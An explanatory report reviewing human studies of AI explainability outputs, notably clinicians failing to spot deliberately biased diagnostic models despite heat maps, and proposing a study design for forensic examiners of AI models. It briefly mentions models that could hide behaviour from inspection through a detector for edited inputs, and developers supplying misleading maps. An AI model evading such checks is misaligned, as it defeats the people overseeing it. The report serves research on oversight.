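The explanation helped people distinguish the AI's correct answers from its incorrect ones, so the gain did not come just from following the AI more often. People agreed with its correct answers 89% of the time, up from 62.5%. When it was wrong, they found the right answer 47.5% of the time, up from 27.5%. In Marusich and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the narratives increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers.

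The verification account fits this result well. A logic question contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can compare each step of the explanation with the text. A written explanation of a visual puzzle is harder to compare with the picture, and the same kind of explanation did not help there. Cohen and colleagues caution that the tasks also differed in the AI model, the quality of its explanations and other respects. Explanations by human experts were also in words that a reader could check, but they helped less, with accuracy of 55.5%, so being checkable may be necessary but not enough. The study did not report confidence on the logic questions, so it can't show whether people became better calibrated.

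### Whether the main outputs allow a check

For an examiner, the thing to verify is a claim about the model, not the model's answer. None of the experiments above tested whether SHAP values, attention maps or influence scores let readers verify such claims. How the outputs work nevertheless gives a fairly clear answer:

| Output | What a reader can check quickly | What would test the claim |
|---|---|---|
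| SHAP values | Whether the values add up to the change in the prediction | Change the feature and query the model again |
| Attention map | Which words have large weights | Remove or replace a word and run the model again |
| Influence scores | What the highest-ranked training examples contain | Train the model again without them |

Checking that SHAP values add up to the correct total is a weak check. In the X-ray case, the total is correct whether the baseline gives the tag zero or −0.45, so it does not show that the examiner chose a suitable baseline. But the values identify a feature, and an examiner who can query the model can often change that feature and see what happens. SHAP values can meet Fok's condition when they come with such a test. Someone who only reads the chart in a report can't verify the claim, and the test could fail if the model contains a hidden detector for edited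 inputs.

An attention map alone can't confirm what caused an answer, but it can save the examiner work if it highlights one word in a long document, since replacing that word usually takes little effort. The examiner should also replace some words that have small attention weights. If those changes alter the answer just as often, the map has not helped to find the cause.

Influence scores are the hardest to verify and may be the most persuasive. Anyone can read the top-ranked document, and if it praises a fraudulent product that an AI financial adviser has recommended, the connection will seem obvious. But reading the document verifies only its content. Testing its influence requires retraining the model, which takes a lot of computation. By Vasconcelos's reasoning, people are most likely to accept an output without checking it when checking is this difficult. An examiner who can't retrain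 even a smaller copy of the model should describe the document as a possible source, however convincing it seems.

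## Accuracy and confidence of clinicians shown explanations

Controlled studies of experts shown explanations have most often tested clinicians. Like forensic examiners, clinicians draw conclusions from incomplete evidence, and their mistakes can do serious harm. But the clinicians in these studies judged patients, not AI systems, so the results are only indirect evidence about forensic conclusions.

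### A trial with deliberately biased models

The trial most similar to forensic work, published in the medical journal *JAMA* in December 2023, tested whether clinicians can catch a model's faults by reviewing explanations of its logic. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues planted biases in diagnostic models and gave clinicians heat maps that could have revealed them. The US Food and Drug Administration had asked developers to make their models' logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians could review it, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

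The participants were 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. In an online survey, each reviewed the symptoms, test results and chest X-rays of nine patients with acute respiratory failure, and assessed how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) was a cause. They judged the first two patients without AI, which gave a baseline. For the next six, they also saw a model's estimates, which came with heat maps for 226 randomly selected participants and without them for the other 231.

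The model was biased for three of the six patients. The trial's registry record, University of Michigan's *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis*, lists three biases, and each participant met one of them:

- The model always rated pneumonia as very likely in patients aged 80 or over.
- The model always rated heart failure as very likely in patients with a body mass index of 30 or more.
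- The model always rated COPD as very likely when the X-ray had a certain processing filter.

AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* gives the share of correct assessments, which was 73% at baseline:

| | Predictions alone | Predictions with heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

The biased model lowered accuracy by 11.3 percentage points without heat maps and by 9.1 points with them. The difference of 2.2 points was not statistically significant. With the standard model, accuracy was 1.5 points higher when clinicians saw heat maps. If the heat maps had exposed the bias, they should have helped much more with the biased model than with the standard one, but the two differences were similar. The Hospitalist reports that most of the drop in accuracy came from clinicians diagnosing conditions the patients did not have.

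For the pneumonia bias, the researchers used a model trained to predict age, and the heat maps shown to clinicians marked bones instead of lungs. For the heart-failure bias, the maps marked body fat, as Michael Sjoding, one of the researchers, explained in Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023). Jabbour had expected clinicians to notice such obvious signs and stop relying on the model.

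There are several possible reasons why they did not. Two thirds of the participants were unaware that AI could be biased against particular groups of patients, so they had no reason to look for bias. Some may have misunderstood the heat maps. Old age and obesity are also real risk factors for pneumonia and heart failure, so a clinician could have understood a map and still found the model's reasoning acceptable.

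Jabbour and colleagues concluded that the explanations "did not help clinicians recognize systematically biased AI models", as quoted by Miliard in *JAMA research*. The evidence for this is indirect because the study mainly measured diagnostic accuracy. A clinician who noticed an odd map might still have thought that an 85-year-old patient had pneumonia. A forensic examiner's task would also be easier in some ways, because the examiner would be looking for a fault from the start and could compare the maps of hundreds of patients, while each participant saw only three biased predictions.

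The trial is therefore strong evidence that heat maps do not protect people who are focused on another question, but weaker evidence about people whose job is to investigate the model. The clinicians assessed how likely each disease was, as a study of calibration would require, but the main result counted each assessment only as right or wrong, so it is evidence about accuracy rather than confidence.

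### Saliency maps on top of a prediction

In 2024, Jin and colleagues asked 35 neurosurgeons to grade brain tumours from 25 MRI scans. The neurosurgeons judged each scan first without AI, then with an AI's prediction, and finally with both the prediction and a SmoothGrad saliency map. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026), a review of 51 studies, reports that their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with the prediction and 88.5% with the map as well. Most of the measured improvement came from the prediction, and the further gain from the map was not statistically significant.

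Of the changes the maps prompted neurosurgeons to make, 69% were right and 31% were wrong, which is better than chance. But the changes must have been rare. If the neurosurgeons had two grades to choose from, every change either corrected a mistake or introduced one, and a net gain of 0.8 points means they changed only about 2% of their answers. They also always saw the map last, so part of this small gain could come from looking at the scan a third time.

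More detailed explanations can make clinicians less accurate. In 2025, Rezaeian and colleagues tested 28 clinicians who diagnosed breast cancer with an AI's help. They compared simple AI output with versions that added the AI's confidence, a map of the suspected tumour, and finally a more detailed map with confidence figures. According to Ud Din and colleagues' summary, accuracy fell as the researchers added detail, and clinicians found the output harder to understand. Their trust in the AI did not change significantly, so trust ratings would not have revealed these problems.

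### Accuracy beside confidence

Few clinical studies report accuracy and confidence in enough detail to compare them. *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* (Sümer, Huber and colleagues, 2025), a preprint on genetic syndromes that affect the face, is one that does. The researchers recruited 31 medical geneticists, most with more than ten years of experience. Each looked at 18 photographs of children, and for each photograph chose one of five syndromes or "unaffected" and rated their confidence on a five-point scale. They then saw an AI's prediction and answered again.

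Eighteen geneticists saw only the AI's prediction. The other 13 also saw a saliency map and a score for how much the eyes, nose and mouth had each contributed. The researchers had chosen the photographs so that the AI was wrong about a third of them. The table shows how much accuracy and confidence changed between the first and second answers.

| | Accuracy, prediction alone | Accuracy, with explanation | Confidence, prediction alone | Confidence, with explanation |
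|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | +19.0 points | +14.6 points | +0.30 | +0.41 |
| AI wrong | −21.3 points | −20.5 points | −0.06 | −0.15 |
| Clear facial features | +13.6 points | +14.4 points | +0.30 | +0.42 |
| Subtle facial features | −2.3 points | −8.3 points | +0.05 | +0.02 |

Overall, clinicians' accuracy rose by 5.6 points when they saw the prediction alone and by 3.1 points when they also saw an explanation, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

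When the AI was wrong, accuracy fell by just over 20 percentage points among geneticists both with and without explanations, yet confidence hardly fell. In the group with explanations, confidence fell by 0.15 points on a five-point scale. Sümer and colleagues take this as a sign that explanations prompted users to examine false predictions more critically. The direction is encouraging, because confidence differed more between cases where the AI was right and cases where it was wrong. But any extra doubt did not reduce the loss of accuracy, which was about the same in both groups.

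The result also resembles Output C in the 100-model example less than it seems. In that example, the examiner was more confident in correct verdicts, but here the researchers grouped confidence ratings by whether the AI was right. A geneticist who kept a correct answer but became less sure of it because the AI disagreed would add to the apparent benefit, even though the loss of confidence was unwarranted.

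Subtle faces are closer to the cases examiners get, since easy cases seldom need an investigation. After advice, geneticists in both groups were on average less accurate on these faces and no less confident. Accuracy fell more in the group shown explanations, but results varied so much between people that the difference may be due to chance.

In other studies, confidence rose more clearly. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023) reports that clinicians were significantly more confident in their own diagnoses when they saw an explanation than when they saw only the AI's prediction. The display also included the AI's confidence, and the clinicians' confidence tended to rise and fall with it, so some of the increase may have come from that figure rather than from the explanation. Copying an AI's stated confidence is sensible if it is well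 calibrated, but otherwise the reader becomes overconfident or underconfident too.

*Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model* (2024) studied six radiologists using a model that explained its answers with scores for visible features and with typical examples. The radiologists said the explanations were helpful and matched their own way of deciding. But the explanations could also increase confidence in the model's wrong predictions. Experts may find it hard to doubt an explanation because it follows their usual reasoning.

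### Skin diagnosis and the order of advice

In August 2026, *Nature Medicine* published a much larger study of written explanations, led by Orson Xu of Columbia University. Nearly 800 lay people and primary care doctors took part, according to Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. They looked at pictures of skin conditions and chose a diagnosis. According to DHInsights, some had only an AI's prediction, while others also received an explanation from a large language model or pictures of similar conditions.

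In MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, lay people became more accurate with AI, but mostly because they deferred to it. They trusted the language model's explanations whether right or wrong, and found vague or generic ones more convincing. Vague explanations may persuade because they leave the reader little to check. Almost any picture of a lesion fits the description "concerning features", but a reader can see whether the lesion's left edge is ragged.

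The doctors were much harder to mislead. According to MIT, incorrect advice did not mislead them, while Columbia more cautiously reports that the effect of persuasive explanations fell sharply with clinical training but did not disappear. The doctors still did best with the prediction alone, so their resistance to bad explanations did not mean that explanations helped them in general. One possible reason is that a doctor who can already interpret the image gains little from the text, and reading it takes attention.

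People in the study also relied more on the AI if they saw an explanation before forming their own view, according to HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis*. Asking people to commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's advice might therefore reduce excessive reliance.

Asking clinicians to record an answer before they see the AI's advice is unlikely to be enough by itself to protect them from wrong advice. All the geneticists in Sümer and colleagues' study gave a diagnosis and a confidence rating first, and their accuracy still fell by just over 20 percentage points when the AI was wrong. The recorded answer is useful, however, because it shows how far the advice moved a clinician and in which direction.

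The AI did better than people when signs of disease were subtle, but worse when a picture contained unusual features or something unrelated to the disease. A hospital tag on an X-ray is unrelated to disease, so human readers may be most useful when a model has learned to rely on details like this.

### What clinicians report and what they do

*A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026) surveyed 33 physicians, of whom 88% agreed that it is important for AI to explain a diagnosis. Half of the participants trusted false AI diagnoses across the explanation methods tested.

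The review by Ud Din and colleagues shows the same difference across a larger body of work. They counted how often studies that had measured an outcome directly reported a positive effect:

| Outcome | Studies | Positive effect |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness in practice | 22 | 91% |
| Understanding | 33 | 76% |
| Trust or confidence | 33 | 73% |
| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 68% |
| Safety when the AI is wrong | 6 | 33% |

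The last row is the most relevant to forensic work and has by far the fewest studies. In one of its six studies, ten clinicians followed the AI in 86% of cases, even though some of the AI's answers were wrong by design.

The 68% for diagnostic decisions is probably too favourable. Ud Din and colleagues count the neurosurgeon study as positive because accuracy rose from 82.5% to 88.5%, although the saliency maps contributed almost none of that rise. A study can also look positive because of its design. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, three radiologists read 912 images without heat maps and then again with them, and their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%. No one read the images twice without heat maps, so practice on the same images could explain some or all of the improvement.

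Of the 51 studies in the review, 33 involved ten clinicians or fewer, and the reviewers rated only eight as having a low risk of bias. Some of those eight are surveys, which can't show whether explanations improve decisions. The low-risk studies that tested saliency or localisation maps on actual diagnoses had consistent results. The neurosurgeons gained nothing measurable from the maps, and the breast-cancer clinicians did worse with more detail. In a hospital emergency department, 45 physicians who saw an AI's predictions with Grad-CAM maps while treating patients did not change their diagnoses. They apparently ignored the predictions too, so this study does not isolate the effect of the maps.

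Sümer and colleagues' study also has a low-risk rating, but the review presents it as evidence of high satisfaction with the explanations. Sümer and colleagues say that users viewed the AI's support positively but were sceptical of the explanations. The review's totals are therefore worth checking against the underlying studies.

Two further studies cited in the review help explain why ratings are misleading. In one, 27 ophthalmologists often overestimated how well they understood six kinds of AI output. In the other, eye tracking showed that physicians paid no more attention to an explanation when the AI's advice was unsafe than when it was safe. People cannot use an explanation to spot a mistake if they have not looked at it closely, which may partly explain the results of Jabbour and colleagues' trial.

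Ud Din and colleagues are more hopeful about explanations that give examples or argue both sides. In one study, 16 clinicians saw similar past cases instead of a heat map, and their accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%. In another, ten clinicians read arguments for and against a diagnosis, and their accuracy improved and their trust became more appropriate. Both displays make the reader compare alternatives, so they are worth testing with forensic examiners. The evidence is still thin. The largest study in favour of example-based explanations had 118 participants who were not medical experts, and it mainly measured their understanding, trust and satisfaction.

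In an earlier review, *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust*, Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues (2024) found only ten studies that had tested practising clinicians. Explanations increased trust in five studies, did not change it significantly in three, and increased or decreased it depending on the explanation in two. They stress that more trust is an improvement only when the AI is trustworthy. In one of the ten studies, 41 medical practitioners were more willing to accept recommendations that came with an explanation, but the explanations did not help them spot incorrect recommendations.

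### Whether expertise protects against persuasion

The skin study suggests that expertise helps people resist a bad explanation, and other work suggests that experts also have less to gain from a good one. In a 2023 study, Gaube and colleagues gave 223 physicians AI advice on X-rays, with or without marks showing where to look. The marks made doctors in internal and emergency medicine more accurate (p = 0.042) but did not significantly improve radiologists' accuracy (p = 0.12). Neither group became more confident.

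A doctor can also easily check a mark on an X-ray by looking at the spot and deciding whether something is there. This may be why the marks helped doctors who could recognise a problem once it was pointed out but could not always find it themselves.

*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports a similar difference with written lists of possible diagnoses from a language model, which helped less experienced physicians but made no difference to specialists. When the model's answers were biased, the less experienced physicians lost much of that benefit, and extra reasoning from the model did not restore it.

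In the melanoma study, by contrast, clinicians who rarely used a dermatoscope, the magnifier for examining skin, became less accurate when the researchers added explanations to the AI's predictions. Those who regularly took part in scientific discussion of the technique gained the most. The explanations imitated a dermatologist's reasoning, so readers probably needed a dermatologist's knowledge to judge them. Whether expertise makes an explanation more useful seems to depend on what the reader must know to check it.

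Wrong predictions lowered the geneticists' accuracy by just over 20 percentage points, even though they were specialists in the task. Rosenbacke and colleagues' review includes a study of 13 radiologists whose confidence was unrelated to their accuracy when they judged images of knees. An expert's confidence therefore cannot safely replace a record of how often that expert is right.

Experience with AI may matter separately from medical skill. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) examined an AI that sometimes withheld its prediction. Clinicians who knew that the AI had withheld a prediction left more conditions untreated than when they worked without AI, as if a withheld prediction meant that nothing was wrong. This happened only to clinicians who had not used AI before. Practice with a tool may teach people how to interpret a withheld prediction,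 but experience can also lead people to dismiss a useful warning, as the data scientists with SHAP charts showed.

### From clinicians to examiners of AI systems

Clinicians who resisted wrong advice could look at the patient's skin and use their medical knowledge to form an opinion independent of the AI. An examiner who asks whether a model relied on a hospital tag can't tell from the picture, even with expertise in fractures or neural networks. The nearest equivalent to the clinicians' check is to remove the tag and query the model again. An examiner who can't do this, such as a regulator who sees only a developer's report, may be closer to the lay people in the skin study than to the doctors, even if the examiner is an expert in AI.

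Clinicians usually work with an AI that is right most of the time, so the main danger is that they accept its answer too readily. A forensic examiner starts work because a system has failed, so the danger may be accepting too readily any output that seems to show a fault, which heat maps of sound models can also do. The clinical trials rarely test for this kind of mistake. In Jabbour and colleagues' trial, a participant who rejected a sound model's advice would have lost some accuracy, but participants did not have to conclude that the model was faulty.

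Time pressure probably makes clinicians more vulnerable than examiners to over-reliance on AI. In an editorial published with Jabbour and colleagues' trial, Rohan Khera and colleagues wrote that the usual pressure of clinical work would make errors from over-reliance worse. An examiner may have days or weeks for a single system, but the extra time helps only if the examiner spends it on checks that could prove the output wrong. Rosenbacke and colleagues also describe interviews with physicians and pharmacists, some of whom skipped explanations that were long or seemed redundant, while some consulted them only to confirm what they already thought. An examiner who already favours a theory could easily do the same with a long list of SHAP values.

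The findings on when clinicians see an explanation, and on how they interpret a tool that returns nothing, should apply more easily to forensic work on AI systems because neither depends on medicine. An examiner can write down a provisional conclusion and a probability before opening any explainability output, which takes a few minutes and leaves a record of what the output changed. When a tool returns nothing, the examiner should ask how often it also returns nothing for models that have the fault.

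## How to design a study that separates calibration from persuasion

Researchers have published thousands of papers on explaining AI models but have tested few of the explanations on people. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025), a review from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, collected 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 had titles or abstracts with phrases such as "user interview" or "human evaluation". Of these, 128 (0.7% of all the papers collected) had tested a method on people.

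The true share is probably higher. The search terms covered "user evaluation" and "human experiment" but not "user study", so they could miss a paper whose abstract used only that phrase. Suh and colleagues cite an earlier review of 300 papers from leading AI conferences that found user tests in about one in five, but they argue that even a tenfold error would raise their own figure only to 7%. They also doubt the quality of the existing tests, because thirteen of the 128 papers did not report how many people took part, several relied on two or three experts, and many asked little more than whether people found the method explainable.

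An examiner in the X-ray case would need a more demanding test. It would have to show whether an explainability output helps people judge if a model relies on the hospital tag, and whether it changes their confidence by the right amount.

### The fingerprint study

Forensic scientists already test their examiners in black-box studies, where only the researchers know the right answers. The researchers assess the examiners' verdicts, regardless of how the examiners reached them.

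The best-known example is *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2011), in which 169 fingerprint examiners compared marks like those left at crime scenes with clear prints from known people. Each examiner received about 100 pairs from a pool of 744. In 520 pairs both prints came from the same finger, and in 224 they did not. To make the non-matching pairs difficult, the researchers searched an FBI database of more than 58 million people for very similar prints.

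Examiners wrongly declared a match in 6 of 4,083 comparisons of prints from different fingers, or 0.1%. They wrongly ruled out a match in 7.5% of comparisons of prints from the same finger. Eighty-five percent of the examiners wrongly ruled out at least one match, although 65% said they were unaware of ever having done so since their training.

A study of AI examiners can copy the known answers, difficult cases and large shared pool used by Ulery and colleagues, but it also has to record the examiners' probabilities. Ulery and colleagues recorded verdicts and difficulty ratings but no probabilities, so their results cannot show whether the examiners were well calibrated.

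### Pairs of models

Suppose researchers want to know whether saliency maps help examiners detect reliance on the tag. They train 60 pairs of X-ray models. Both models in a pair learn from the same X-rays, with tags on the same number of images. For one model, most of the tags are on images of fractures, as at the trauma centre, and for the other, the researchers place the tags at random. Tags therefore help predict fractures only in the first model's training data.

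A model trained on suspicious data may not have learned the shortcut, so the researchers add the tag to some images, remove it from others and count how many answers change, as Adebayo and colleagues did. They keep only pairs in which one model clearly reacts to the tag and its twin hardly does. They can't use saliency maps for this step because they are testing those maps.

Each case file describes an incident and contains a few dozen X-rays with the model's answers, including several missed fractures. The sound twin is "sound" only in that it doesn't rely on the planted mark. It must have missed fractures too, perhaps because a clinic's scanner produces darker images. If only the defective models came with a record of failures, examiners could reach the right verdict from that alone.

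The planted mark should vary between pairs, because an examiner who discovered the hospital tag in the first case would otherwise look for it in all the others. In some pairs the mark is the tag, and in others it is a ruler, a printed letter or a dark border. The examiner states whether each model relies on a mark that has nothing to do with the bone and, if so, which one.

Each examiner judges 12 cases from 12 different pairs. A computer picks one model from each pair at random, and the researchers tell examiners that every model has a 50% chance of being defective. *Forensic Fingerprint Examiner Performance, from Hicklin et al. 2025* (To and Cuellar, 2026) describes a newer fingerprint study in which participants did not learn the proportion of matching pairs. Withholding the proportion is closer to casework, but in a calibration study, an examiner who guessed that only one model in ten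 was defective would give poor probabilities because of that guess, whatever the output contributed. The random draw also keeps examiners from adjusting their verdicts to reach an even split of six and six.

### Six groups of examiners

Every examiner first studies the case file without any output. The researchers randomly assign each examiner to one of six groups, which determines what happens next. All six groups then have ten more minutes.

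| Group | What the examiner receives | Why the study needs it |
|---|---|---|
| No output | The same file again | To measure the effect of a second look |
| Genuine | The model's own saliency maps | To measure the effect of the method as examiners would use it |
| Placebo | Another model's maps of the same X-rays | To measure the effect of having a map at all |
| Misleading | The maps of the model's twin | To see how far examiners follow a wrong map |
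| Oracle | Artificial maps that highlight the mark only if the model uses it | To see how well examiners can read this kind of display |
| Direct tests | Software for editing the X-rays and querying the model | To see what else the ten minutes could achieve |

Without the "no output" group, researchers would attribute to the maps any improvement that came from thinking again. The puzzle experiment by Cohen and colleagues and the neurosurgeon study both have this weakness.

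Most researchers only compare an explanation with no explanation, according to *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (2018), which also reports a proposal to use placebo explanations instead of no explanation. Some later studies have used them. The reason, according to *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), is that even a meaningless number presented as an explanation can make both AI experts and other people trust a system too much.

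Lukassen and colleagues used a narrative about a different forecast as their placebo, and an attentive reader could have noticed that its details did not fit. Here, the borrowed maps show the same X-rays, so nothing looks out of place. The computer must also choose at random whether the maps come from a defective model or a sound one with the same kind of mark. If they always came from sound models, they would push examiners towards the verdict "sound", which would be right half the time by chance. The random choice makes the placebo's likelihood ratio exactly 1.

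The screen should look and behave the same for everyone. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), most of the screen blurred whenever the AI gave an explanation. People without explanations did not see the blur, so any difference between the groups could be due to the blur rather than the explanations.

The study includes misleading maps because real examiners can also encounter misleading outputs, whether from a dishonest developer or an unsuitable baseline. These maps may seem unfair to the participants, who should learn about them when the study ends. If genuine maps don't help, the oracle group's results indicate whether the maps contained too little information or the examiners couldn't read them.

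High accuracy in the direct-test group would show that examiners think of the right mark to remove, and that they can do the test and interpret the result in ten minutes. It would not independently confirm the researchers' labels, because this group uses the same kind of test as the answer key. The comparison is still the one an investigator with a limited budget needs.

### What examiners know and when they know it

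Half of the examiners in each group receive a note at the start of every case saying that a colleague suspects the model relies on a certain mark. The researchers attach the same note to the defective model and its sound twin, so examiners cannot tell from the note which one they have. The note can still help by directing their attention to the right place, but it can also do harm if they start to see reliance on the mark everywhere. Better-directed attention would raise sensitivity, while general suspicion would only shift response bias.

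There is good reason to expect harm. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* cites a systematic review by Cooper and Meterko in which 29 studies from 14 forensic disciplines showed that confirmation bias influenced judgments. For example, some fingerprint examiners abandoned their own earlier match after hearing that others had considered it a mistake.

An experiment on face recognition resembles the X-ray study even more closely. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, participants compared an offender's face with three candidates that software had supposedly found. The researchers assigned similarity scores to the candidates at random, so the scores were in effect a placebo output. Participants still thought a face looked more like the offender's when it had a higher score. All the candidates were innocent,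 yet 74% of participants picked one. Some of them would no doubt have done so without the scores, so the 74% does not measure the bias.

The order of information matters too. The FBI wrongly linked Brandon Mayfield to the 2004 Madrid bombing through a fingerprint, and *Biased and Biasing* reports that an official inquiry blamed the error partly on circular reasoning. An examiner who has studied the suspect's print may start to find its features in the unclear mark from the scene. In *Linear Sequential Unmasking–Expanded (LSU-E)*, Dror and Kukucka (2021) propose that experts control the order in which they see information. According to *Evaluating the validity of testimony*, experts using this method examine the evidence itself and form an opinion before they see anything else, then review other information starting with the most objective and least biasing. CSAFE's *A Practical Tool for Information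 Management in Forensic Decisions* (2025) is meant to help laboratories do this in ordinary casework.

In the X-ray study, examiners give a verdict and a probability after reading the case file but before opening the maps. They then answer again, so the researchers can see what each map changed. Giving a first answer might make some examiners reluctant to change it. A small additional group that answers only once, after seeing the maps, would show whether this happens.

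### Paying for honest probabilities

Examiners need a reason to report how confident they really are. If researchers pay only for correct verdicts, an examiner who is 60% sure loses nothing by writing 99%. Researchers should instead pay according to the Brier score, which rewards honest probabilities. For example, an answer could earn $20 minus $20 times the squared error. A certain and correct answer would then earn $20, a certain and wrong one would earn nothing, and an answer of 50% would earn $15 either way.

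The study should pay each examiner for one of their 24 answers, picked at random by the computer. Examiners then have the same reason to take care over the first answer as the second, and cannot make up for a reckless answer in one case with a cautious one in another. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) used a similar principle in an experiment where members of the public judged an AI's assessments of skin lesions. Participants earned a bonus for estimating the quality of the AI's predictions accurately, so they gained nothing by expressing more or less trust.

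### Inconclusive verdicts

The study should let participants answer "inconclusive", as real examiners sometimes do. Forensic scientists disagree about how to count such answers. In a study of handwriting examiners, participants wrongly attributed samples by different people to the same writer 114 times in 3,713 decisions, or 3.1%. Kukucka (2022), in *On the (mis)calculation of forensic science error rates*, objected that the 3,713 decisions included inconclusive answers, and that the rate was 3.6% without them. He also wanted to count wrong answers of "probably" the same writer as errors. Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues (2022), in *Reply to Kukucka*, answered that they had reported several rates, including his, and that examiners use "probably" and "definitely" for different strengths of evidence.

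The choice can matter much more than it did there. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* describes a commercial firearms test in which almost half of the responses were inconclusive, and there was no clear rule for deciding which of those were acceptable. An examiner who answers "inconclusive" whenever a case is difficult can have an error rate of zero and still be of little use.

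Swofford, Lund and colleagues (2024), in *Inconclusive decisions and error rates in forensic science*, argue that an inconclusive answer is neither right nor wrong, and that researchers should publish the full table of answers. They compare two hypothetical methods, both with 1% false identifications and 1% false exclusions. Examiners using the first method are inconclusive about 10% of matching pairs and 40% of non-matching pairs, while those using the second are inconclusive about 40% of matching pairs and 10% of non-matching pairs. So although the error rates are identical, an inconclusive answer from the first method is evidence against a match (a likelihood ratio of 0.25), and one from the second is evidence for a match (a ratio of 4).

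In the X-ray study, examiners who choose "inconclusive" must also give a probability. The researchers can then calculate a Brier score for every case without deciding whether "inconclusive" counts as right. This also removes most of the dispute over how to score "probably", because a wrong verdict at 60% is penalized much less than a wrong verdict at 99%. The researchers should still report how often each group chose "inconclusive". If placebo maps turn many inconclusive answers into firm verdicts, they are persuading examiners to make accusations or clear models without new evidence.

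### Separating information from persuasion

Comparing the genuine and placebo groups isolates the effect of information, because both groups see the same kind of picture but only the genuine map depends on the model under investigation. Comparing the placebo group with the group that had no output isolates the effect of persuasion, because a placebo map gives examiners no reason to change their minds.

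Researchers can't detect this persuasion from the average probability that examiners assign to a defect. Suppose examiners start at 50%, then move to 70% when a borrowed map highlights the tag and to 30% when it does not. If half of the maps highlight the tag, the average stays at 50%. But confidence in the verdict rises from 50% to 70% with no gain in accuracy, and the Brier score worsens from 0.25 to 0.29. The researchers should therefore record what each borrowed map appears to show and measure how far examiners' estimates move towards it.

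A study needs both comparisons. The comparison with the placebo shows whether examiners use information in the map, and the comparison with no output shows whether having the map helps them. Suppose examiners are right 60% of the time unaided and adopt whatever the map suggests in half of the cases. With a placebo map, which is right half of the time, their accuracy falls to 55%. With a genuine map that is right 60% of the time, it stays at 60%. The genuine maps beat the placebo by 5 points, yet these examiners would have done just as well without any maps.

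The table gives some possible results. Each cell contains the percentage of right verdicts followed by the average stated confidence.

| No output | Placebo | Genuine | Oracle | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 / 60 | 60 / 60 | 70 / 70 | 90 / 90 | The maps inform examiners, and the added confidence is earned |
| 60 / 60 | 60 / 75 | 60 / 75 | 90 / 90 | The maps persuade without informing |
| 60 / 60 | 60 / 70 | 70 / 80 | 90 / 90 | The maps do both, and half of the added confidence is unearned |
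| 60 / 60 | 55 / 60 | 60 / 60 | 90 / 90 | The maps contain some information, but examiners do as well without them |
| 60 / 60 | 60 / 60 | 60 / 60 | 90 / 90 | Examiners can read such maps, but the genuine ones add nothing they can use |
| 60 / 60 | 60 / 60 | 60 / 60 | 60 / 60 | Examiners cannot read such maps, so better content would not help |

The two remaining groups provide comparisons for these results. If examiners reach the right verdict 85% of the time with direct tests and 70% with genuine maps, the maps are informative, but the ten minutes are better spent on direct tests. If examiners with misleading maps are right only 40% of the time, they are trusting the maps over the case file.

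Averages can hide an effect like that of Output C in the 100-model example, so the main outcome should be the Brier score, with accuracy and confidence reported alongside it to explain any difference. The researchers should publish this choice before they collect data, because six groups and several measures allow many comparisons, and some will look impressive by chance.

Researchers also need to decide in advance what would count as no effect. In their study with AI judges, Lukassen and colleagues treated a difference of up to about 5 percentage points either way as too small to matter, and required a 95% probability that the true effect was that small before counting it as no effect. When they compared judges who had all the information, including a narrative, with judges who had only the basic inputs, that probability was about 35%. The difference was not statistically significant, but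 the data could not rule out an effect large enough to matter.

### How many examiners

Suppose the researchers want to detect a rise in accuracy from 60% to 70%. They accept a 5% risk of announcing an effect that does not exist, and want an 80% chance of detecting a real one (80% power). If all verdicts were independent, the number of verdicts in each group would be:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.3) / (0.7 − 0.6)² ≈ 353

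The values 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal-curve values for the 5% risk and the 80% power. The middle term is the natural variation in right and wrong verdicts.

Verdicts by the same person are not independent, because a skilled examiner tends to be right more often than others. If each examiner judges 12 cases and the correlation between any two of their verdicts is 0.1, researchers have to multiply the number of verdicts they would need if all verdicts were independent by 1 + (12 − 1) × 0.1 = 2.1. This gives about 742 verdicts, or 62 examiners, in each group, so six groups need 372 examiners.

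Giving each examiner more cases has a limited benefit. With 24 cases each, a group would still need 49 examiners, and no number of cases would bring that below 36. Detecting a smaller effect, such as a rise from 60% to 65%, would take about 257 examiners in each group. Testing whether the maps help 10 points more when examiners have received the colleague's note takes about four times as many examiners as detecting a 10-point effect overall, because it compares two differences, each based on half of the examiners.

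These numbers are for accuracy. The number needed for the Brier score depends on how much the scores vary, which the researchers would have to estimate in a pilot. Adjusting for each examiner's first answers should reduce the number somewhat, because those answers already reflect some of the differences between examiners.

### Why both examiners and cases are samples

The researchers want to draw conclusions about examiners who did not take part and models that nobody has investigated yet, so their analysis must allow for chance in which examiners and models the study included.

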